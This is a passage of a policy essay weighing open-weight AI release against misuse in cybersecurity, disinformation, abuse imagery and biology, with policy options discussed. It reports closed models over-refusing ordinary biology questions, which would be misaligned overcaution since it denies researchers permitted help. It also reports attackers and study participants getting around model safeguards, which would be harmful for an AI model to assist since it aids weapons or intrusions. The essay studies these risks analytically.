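The second row comes from a survey of 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Todd points out in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The real number of fixes is therefore higher than 9,300, but outsiders don't know by how much.

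The harshest assessment, in the third row, comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company, calls the result a "staggering failure". Between September and November, Anthropic's record grew by almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

Dividing 217 by 37,966 makes the project look worse than it is, because the larger number includes suspected flaws that no human has examined and the record of fixes is incomplete. Garrity noticed in September that the record listed 202 fixes while Anthropic's summary page counted 421 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The last row of the table, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), is a fairer measure because it leaves out most of the untested suspected flaws.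 Even by that measure, people had fixed only about one flaw in eight.

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and they were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and someone had to confirm that it was real first. Independent security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated serious and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as it had rated them. Garrity reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

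Companies that fix their own products have done much better. According to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, Google had patched 62 Chrome flaws that an unreleased Claude model found. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Browsers normally update themselves, so a fix like Google's protects a huge number of people who have never heard of Glasswing. The last column of the exposure example shows this situation, where trusted access works best.

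Secrecy has also caused some delay for volunteer projects. By September, fewer than a tenth of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer, because people had to check them first. At least 18 flaws were already fixed by the time Anthropic reported them. A maintainer with direct access to the model could have looked for flaws without waiting for Anthropic's reports.

The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which mainly shows that Claude reports the same flaw more than once. VulnCheck sees the increase as another sign of delay, and Garrity takes it to mean that other people find the flaws while Anthropic holds on to them. But Anthropic (2026) uses "duplicate" in this record for two of its own findings that turn out to be the same flaw.

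It isn't obvious that open release would have got more flaws fixed. If too few people can check reports and write safe patches, many more people hunting for flaws would lengthen the queue. In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanning service that sends them findings no human has checked. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published their verdicts on 25 of 34 reports by November. They decided that 19 were not security flaws and rated the other six as minor.

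Wider access helps organisations that can repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a product for this purpose in the spring, its business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, which is well above the open-source programme's figures. This supports giving good models to many defenders, but it doesn't show that they need the weights, because these customers all used a hosted service.

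Very few of the flaws seem to have led to attacks. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI by anyone, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which Todd describes as roughly the usual rate for software flaws. Garrity concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start for defenders would also keep the number low, because they would have patched many of the flaws before attackers learned about them. The count also can't include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

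### Repair tools that anyone can download

The US defence research agency DARPA took a more open approach with its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that search open-source programs for flaws and write patches without human help. To test the systems, DARPA planted flaws in real programs. In the final, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. The finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software, and four did so immediately.

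The systems in DARPA's competition patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, while maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws in Glasswing's first count. These figures measure different things, because DARPA counted a patch when it passed the competition's tests, whereas with Glasswing a maintainer has to trust the report, make sure the patch breaks nothing else and publish it. The contrast suggests that AI can already write many of the patches, and that getting people to accept them is the slow part.

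Maintainers can run the tools from DARPA's competition without applying to anyone, which Glasswing doesn't allow. Attackers can download them too, but much of what the tools do is write and test patches, which attackers have little use for. Most of the teams, however, relied heavily on closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and published only the software that directs them. The competition is therefore good evidence for shared platforms but much weaker evidence for open weights.

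A developer can take a middle course between open release and secrecy by publishing its methods for checking and patching code while restricting the model that is best at finding flaws. Anthropic has done something similar by sharing some of its Glasswing tools with customers' security teams, though only on request.

### Which models do attackers use?

Limits on releasing weights might slow attackers down if they mostly used open-weight models, but would do little except deprive defenders of open weights if attackers mostly used closed ones. The public evidence is patchy, but attackers clearly use both.

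In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic launches Claude Code Security for autonomous vulnerability scanning* also mentions reports of state-sponsored attackers using Anthropic's models to find software flaws. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that malware it linked to Russian hackers was using an open-weight Qwen model. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so the attackers didn't have to run it on their own machines.

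Counting such cases would probably overstate the role of closed models. A company that hosts a model can see suspicious requests and publish a report about them, but nobody can watch a model on an attacker's own computer. Victims often can't tell which model was used, either. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of its intruder's actions and still couldn't identify the model.

The Claude case supports the advocates' claim that determined attackers can get around the rules of a closed service. But because the service was closed, Anthropic was able to notice the campaign, ban the accounts and warn the victims. With downloaded weights, the attackers could have carried on. Neither case involved a model that its developer was withholding from the public, so we can't learn from them how soon attackers get an equivalent of such a model, which is the date that matters most in the exposure example.

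The measured lag of open models is a rough upper limit on how long a restriction can delay attackers. Once an open model can match Mythos Preview, any attacker with enough hardware can have that ability, whatever Anthropic does. A capable state might get it sooner by training its own model or stealing one. Criminals who can use a good model but can't build one are in the middle group that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, so a restriction probably delays them the most.

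### Weaknesses that two companies are keeping secret

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement, the companies described the weaknesses as mathematical and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government first, have restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

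Secrecy hinders defenders less here than it does with an ordinary bug. A bank can replace its old cryptography without knowing how to break it, whereas a maintainer has to know where a flaw is to fix it. The bank needs a believable warning and a better replacement. US standards designed to withstand future quantum computers already provide the replacement. Those standards use different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses don't affect them.

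Switching is slow, though, because cryptography is built into so many systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several years and now aim to finish switching in the first half of 2027. If they published their methods today, attackers could start work at once, while most defenders would still need months or years to switch. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, this is a clear case for warning people and withholding the details.

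The warning still has drawbacks. Attackers now know that there are weaknesses to find, but the statement doesn't name the vulnerable algorithms, so an organisation with thousands of systems can't easily tell which to replace first. Independent cryptographers can't check the results or look for a simpler temporary fix. A secret result is also much less useful than a public factoring record for deciding when to retire old keys.

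The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*). The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing the research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

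That is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but it also limits how long secrecy can protect anyone. If another laboratory's models are only about six months behind, it could find the same weaknesses by the middle of 2027, about when OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish switching to better cryptography and well before many banks and governments do. Some of the damage may also be impossible to prevent. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages can read them once a method becomes available, even if the sender has since switched.

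## Does the defenders' argument hold outside cybersecurity?

A software maker can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers. Outside cybersecurity, people misuse models to write scam emails, spread false news and make sexual images of real people, and they might one day use them to produce a dangerous biological virus. Defenders have no equivalent of a software update for some of these harms.

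Whether the argument holds in other fields depends mostly on whether defenders can use the same model as attackers, how quickly they can deploy a defence, and whether a single successful attack does irreversible damage.

An example with invented numbers shows why defenders' speed matters. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month and defenders stop 90% of them, so 10 succeed. A new open model doubles the attempts to 200, but also lets defenders install a better defence that stops 96%, so only 8 succeed, two fewer than before. Until they install it, 20 succeed each month, 10 more than before. If installation takes one month, defenders make up for the 10 extra successes in five months. If it takes three years, there are 360 extra successes, and making up for them takes 15 years.

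The example also depends on good months making up for bad ones, which is roughly true when the harm is stolen money but not when it is a pandemic.

### Six steps for judging what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for assessing marginal risk, one harm at a time:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
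2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models or older tools.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Showing that an open model can describe a dangerous virus is only part of this work, because the model may add very little if the same facts are on Wikipedia. The team applied the steps to seven earlier studies of different harms and judged six of them incomplete. By this they meant that the studies weren't enough to show that open models had made society less safe, not that they were wrong.

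The method's authors acknowledge that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Step 4 also puts the burden of proof on critics, and a lack of evidence may just mean that nobody has looked. Several authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

### Phishing

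Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or sending money, and a language model can write a different one for each victim at almost no cost. Kapoor and colleagues found that a 2023 study of this threat had left out existing defences and offered no evidence that open models added to the risk. They pointed out that email services and operating systems already filter out phishing messages, whether a person or a model wrote them.

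The defenders' argument holds fairly well here. A filter can use a language model to read incoming mail, and a large email provider can update its filter for every customer at once. Banks can sometimes recover a payment, and companies can reset a password. But filters that look for thousands of copies of the same message are less effective when each message is different, and one stolen password may be enough to get into a company's network.

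Keeping models closed wouldn't prevent much phishing either. If someone asks for a polite email reminding a customer to pay an invoice, the company that runs the model can't easily tell whether the request comes from a criminal or an accountant.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for scams and fraud was well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious it was remained limited. The 2024 conclusion about filters is therefore still plausible, but largely untested.

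### Grover and machine-written news

The best-known evidence that one model can serve both attackers and defenders comes from an experiment with fake news. In 2019 Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2 built Grover, a model that could write a news article from a headline. They then trained several models, including Grover, to tell Grover's articles from real ones. Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the other models and 50% for guessing.

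The team's explanation was that a generator leaves faint statistical traces in its choice of words and a model built the same way is good at detecting them. They concluded that publishing strong generators helps defenders. Five years later, Kapoor and colleagues still cited Grover as an example of a model contributing to defence.

Grover's advantage was not a general rule. Later in 2019 OpenAI found that the best detector for GPT-2's text used RoBERTa, a model with a different design that isn't meant for writing text. It was right about 95% of the time and did better than a detector built from GPT-2 itself. Detection then became much harder as models improved. In January 2023 OpenAI launched a public detector that recognised only 26% of AI-written text in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because it was too inaccurate. That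 detector had a harder task than Grover because it had to recognise text from many different models, as anyone checking real news also must.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be less useful now than in 2019. So many honest people write with AI that machine-written text is no longer suspicious in itself, and detecting it doesn't show whether a story is true. Platforms can instead look for groups of fake accounts that spread the same story, which doesn't require the weights of the model that wrote it. Defenders can also publish corrections quickly, though a correction may come too late if the story spreads the day before an election.

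### Sexual images made without consent

Kapoor and colleagues reached a much more worrying conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them with earlier AI tools. But open image models made this easier. Someone could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and others could then use that version without any skill. Many of the models run on a laptop or even a phone, and users can easily get around their safeguards.

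The team judged that open models added considerable risk that would be hard to defend against. They thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, so they favoured acting against versions made specifically for this abuse and against the distribution of the images.

Hosted services have since become part of the problem too. In January 2026 X limited image editing by its chatbot Grok after reports that people had used it to sexualise pictures of women and children, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). X could make that change for all Grok users, however late, but nobody can change an image model on someone else's laptop.

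Victims of AI-generated non-consensual intimate images gain almost nothing from being able to download the model used to make them. They need platforms to take the images down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII already coordinates this for known images. Even after a successful takedown, people who have saved a copy can post it again.

### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that monitors child sexual abuse material online, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. IWF (2026) also reported finding more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The count rose from just over 4,500 to 6,310, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

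These figures cover only what the analysts found and judged to be illegal, so they partly reflect how and where the analysts searched. They also don't show which models people used, so we can't tell from them how much of the rise is due to open models. But open image models are well suited to this abuse, because offenders can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and run it where no company can see them. British law now makes it a crime to adapt a model to produce such material or to distribute one adapted that way.

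It is hard to think of a defensive use that could offset this harm. Software that recognises abuse images can help platforms block them, and in October IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026) called for nudity-blocking technology on teenagers' phones. An open model could suit this, because it could run on the phone without sending a child's pictures to a company. But blocking requires a model that recognises images, and a developer can release one without also releasing the image-generating model that offenders need.

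Children can also report images of themselves to Report Remove, a service that works to keep the images off the internet. This limits the damage but can't undo it. By the time of the IWF's 2026 figures, the service had received 420 reports that year from children who believed someone had faked or manipulated a picture of them to look explicit, already more than the 397 in all of 2025.

Better safeguards in new image models, such as careful filtering of their training data, would make those models harder to misuse but would not affect the models offenders already have.

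### Why biology might favour attackers

In the reply Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei gave biology, where defence takes years, as his example of a field that may favour attackers. His best case for defenders is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. A model may help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but defenders still have to test it on people, manufacture it and get it to billions of patients, none of which an attacker has to do.

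Governments could narrow the gap in advance, for example by stockpiling masks and requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. These measures don't depend on whether anyone can download a model.

The usual reply is that attackers aren't held back by a lack of information. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that models help with research and planning, but argues that most of the difficult steps require equipment, materials and practical skill. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the project has less than a 1% chance. Making one step certain would only raise that to about 1.6%.

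The same arithmetic is less reassuring if a model helps a little with every step. Raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to 70% would raise the overall chance about tenfold, from 0.8% to 8.2%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether models can help with laboratory work as well as planning.

### What happened when novices tried

Early studies covered only planning. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI found at most a small, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants, and RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model.

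The largest laboratory trial came later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. The participants worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

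Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In a cell-growing task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. Across all tasks, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

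So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the trial, casts doubt on the idea that practical skill was the main obstacle. It drew on participants' chats and notebooks for one task, which began with a choice they could make at a computer. The trial's results listed 56 people with models as choosing correctly, but only 29 of them had gone on to use a plan that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the success rate that the original count implied. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said that models would often "rapidly produce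 answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Bad advice therefore probably explains some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and SecureBio (a non-profit that tests models for biological risks) report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Experts also disagree about how hard the practical skills are to learn. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from a mentor, and notes that students may need more than 50 attempts to measure out a liquid properly. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that a novice can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They agree that learning to work out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed takes years, but argue that the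 simplest forms of misuse don't require that ability. Since someone can make 50 attempts in a few days, the two sides disagree mainly about how much expert judgement an attacker would need.

Models help novices much more with work they can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This weakens the assumption that a closed model keeps such information out of reach.

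### How much do open models add?

Hong and colleagues didn't test any open-weight models, and Zhang and colleagues name only closed models. But open models were about four to seven months behind the frontier in 2026, so the best ones are now probably more capable than the mid-2025 models in the laboratory trial. That trial is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how much today's open models could help a novice.

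The best direct evidence on open models comes from written tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the company's own Beam, on several tests made by SecureBio. SecureBio had earlier tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 on similar questions:

| Subject of the test | Score that beats a typical expert | Best of the 13 open models | GPT-5.5 |
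|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| General molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

The comparison is rough, because different teams ran the tests and Reflection AI used a later version of the first test. Still, closed models don't seem to contain much knowledge that open ones lack, though some refuse far more often. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions about pathogens, while Beam refused 4.9% of the questions on rare expert knowledge, the second-highest rate among the 13 open models.

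Reflection AI compared Beam with what similar open models already make possible and concluded that Beam doesn't materially expand the threat. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect of one release, but it can miss the cumulative effect of many. If ten successive models each increase a risk by 5%, together they increase it by 63%. To detect this, evaluators also need to compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do with a search engine.

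Defenders in biology do benefit from open models. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. A specialist scored the answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85% and the answer from Claude Opus 5 at 75%. This was one question with one judge, but the researcher says that leading closed models often refuse ordinary biology questions.

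Professional biologists may also get more out of a model than novices, because they have laboratories and can recognise a wrong answer. Most of them want to cure diseases, so an open model probably helps many more defenders than attackers. But that majority matters less when one attacker could start a pandemic. Companies with closed models could also meet much of the defenders' need by giving approved laboratories access with fewer refusals, as they now do for security teams.

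None of these studies shows that an open model has enabled a novice to make a weapon. But waiting for demonstrated harm, as the July letter proposed, is a poor rule in biology, because the first such harm could be a pandemic.

### Where the argument fits

The defenders' argument is strongest where defenders can use a model quickly and repair most of the damage:

| Harm | Does the same model help defenders? | How fast can they deploy a defence? | Can they undo a successful attack? | How well does the argument fit? |
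|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software | Yes, to find and fix them | Hours to months | Often, but not the theft of data | Well, if people install the fixes |
| Phishing | Yes, in filters | Days | Often, at least in part | Fairly well |
| Machine-written disinformation | A little, since detection is unreliable | Days, for removing fake accounts | Partly | Weakly |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | Hardly | Days, for removing known copies | No | Badly |
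| Child sexual abuse images | Hardly, since recognising images takes a different kind of model | Days, for blocking known copies | No | Very badly |
| Biological weapons | Yes, in research | Months to years | No | Badly, if models can give attackers substantial help |

The last row is the most uncertain, because nobody knows how much help a novice would get from the best models of late 2026. A mistake there would also do the most harm.

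A developer can't release a language model for some of these purposes and not for others. The same weights that improve a phishing filter may also contain the biological knowledge that worries Amodei, unless the developer has kept it out or removed it before release.

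## Whom would limits on open release bind?

Defenders and attackers can use the same weights, so keeping a dangerous ability from attackers requires limiting the release itself. People use "restricting open release" to mean at least five measures. A government can ban developers from publishing weights, ban businesses from using foreign models, or require tests before release. A developer can release a model in stages. Export controls can cover the chips used to train models or access to a finished model.

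| Measure | Who has to obey | Who can get around it | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing weights | Developers in that country | Foreign developers, thieves and anyone with an older download | New models they can run and change themselves |
| Ban on using foreign models | Businesses and public bodies in that country | Criminals, spies and private users | Cheap models, unless a domestic one is as good |
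| Tests before release | Developers of capable models | Developers outside the law's reach | Time, and any model that fails |
| Staged release | The developer that chooses it | Anyone who can build or steal an equivalent | Access for weeks or months |
| Export controls on chips | Chip makers and data centres | Smugglers, and companies that rent chips in a third country | Computing power, for researchers in the countries affected |
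| Export controls on a hosted model | The company that runs it | Attackers who use a different model | The service, possibly overnight |

A ban on releasing weights would restrict even some people who don't respect the law, because someone who can't afford to train a model can't download one that nobody has published. Advocates of open release often say that restrictions bind only honest people, but that describes a ban on using foreign models much better, because a criminal can ignore it.

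### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the best-known early test of staged release. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. The gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

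Outside partners did some of the analysis. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The medium version scored 6.07 out of 10, the large one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, so misuse was clearly possible. When it released the full model, however, OpenAI reported that it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no cases of anyone doing it.

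Advocates of openness can read this as proof that the fears were exaggerated, and supporters of staged release as proof that caution worked. GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. Nobody can compare this outcome with what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 all at once. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat and that motivated people could build such a model without its help.

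Several people set out to replicate GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full model. CSET recounts that one of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. Other developers released larger language models before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. The policy therefore bound OpenAI and, through persuasion, at least one other person. Researchers who wanted to check OpenAI's results on the full model had to wait nine months, which many of them resented.

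In another form of staged release, the developer offers a model as a hosted service first and publishes the weights later. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Such a delay works only if the developer can keep the weights secret until the planned release.

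### Official positions

NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US government's main study of the question, recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them, because there was too little evidence to predict what future models would do. It suggested watching for early warnings, such as new abilities in closed models, since open models would probably have similar ones within months or years.

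That warning period has become shorter. One organisation told NTIA that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones, and another put the gap at six months to a year. In 2026 it was roughly four to seven months, which leaves little time to notice a dangerous ability, agree on a rule and enforce it. NTIA also had to leave out models with fewer than 10 billion weights, because the presidential order that commissioned its study excluded them, but it warned that small models were catching up with larger ones. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

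The European Union's AI Act exempts developers from preparing technical documentation for a general-purpose model if they publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. A licence that restricts who may use the model, or for what, probably doesn't qualify, which would exclude several of the largest "open" models of 2026.

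The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and about 5.5 trillion tokens, needed roughly 10²⁴, a tenth of the limit. A model that used 300 billion weights for each token would reach the limit on the same amount of text. Developers of open models above the limit have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, as Tse and colleagues explain. Someone who substantially modifies a downloaded model can also become its legal provider and take on duties. This is sensible in principle, but it depends on regulators being able to find that person.

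The *International AI Safety Report*, which many governments back, says that the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the added risk, but that there are fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard an open model. Its 2026 edition lists the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised to write one. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model that the company rates as high risk, and that of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, mentions open release only for its lowest risk level. None of the 12 companies is Chinese, so the list leaves out the developers of most of the strongest open models. The frameworks are also voluntary, and outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow them.

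### The American dispute over Chinese models

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, US officials looked for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. The options included security warnings and limits on government purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology.

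The industry's open letter followed within days. When Anthropic refused to sign it, critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*).

By mid-October the government had not put the developers on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that combined bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

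In November officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that it was unclear whether the idea had much support, and that the government had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. Two Republican House committee chairmen were investigating American users of Chinese models. They wrote to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, to DoorDash, and to the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built one of its own models on a version of Kimi. One of the government's own websites had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

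Amodei's objection that a ban on business use would miss the attackers is hard to answer when the concern is cyberattacks or biological weapons. But many supporters of a crackdown worry instead that American companies will come to depend on Chinese AI, and a ban would bind those companies. John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, also argues that risks such as a hidden backdoor remain when a company runs a Chinese model on its own computers.

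Whether that justifies a ban depends on what the companies would lose. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models, all hosted by approved American providers that keep its data separate, so the usual fear of sending data to China doesn't apply. Even a disclosure rule could be hard to apply, because a company can't disclose what its supplier hasn't told it. Cursor's customers, for example, may not know that they are using a model derived from Kimi.

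### Chips, distillation and tests

Amodei's own proposals follow from the order in which he ranks the dangers. In Anthropic's July reply, he puts first the risk that an authoritarian government builds the world's most powerful AI and uses it for conquest or repression. Openness hardly matters to that risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Misuse by attackers comes second. He proposes three measures:

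- Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
- Act against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- Require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Chips are much easier to control than software. They are scarce physical objects that officials can trace, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). But for years Chinese developers could use advanced American chips without owning them, by renting them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the US tightened the rules. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify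 their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries need extra licences.

The US rules on China's access to AI chips exempt systems used by online retailers and social media companies (The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026)). Their effect may depend heavily on how officials treat Alibaba, which is an online retailer and also trains Qwen. Chip controls also work slowly. They can weaken or delay the next Chinese model, but they don't affect the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

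Distillation is harder to police by law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest legal claim against it, but a contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. The firm also finds it odd that an industry sued for training on allegedly pirated books is complaining about distillation.

Mandatory tests are the most relevant to open release, because they would allow a harmless open model and stop a dangerous one. One worry is that a large company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small team. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but doesn't want AI companies alone to set the thresholds.

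The tests would also have to be global, and Amodei accepts that even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would hurt China too. Without global tests, one company's caution does little to restrain another. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. *Beyond the Binary* notes that DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated that May, outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, but nobody outside DeepSeek could require the company to test for it.

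### The order that shut down two closed models

The most abrupt American restriction of 2026 applied to closed models. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models it had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

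Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials had learned from Amazon that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

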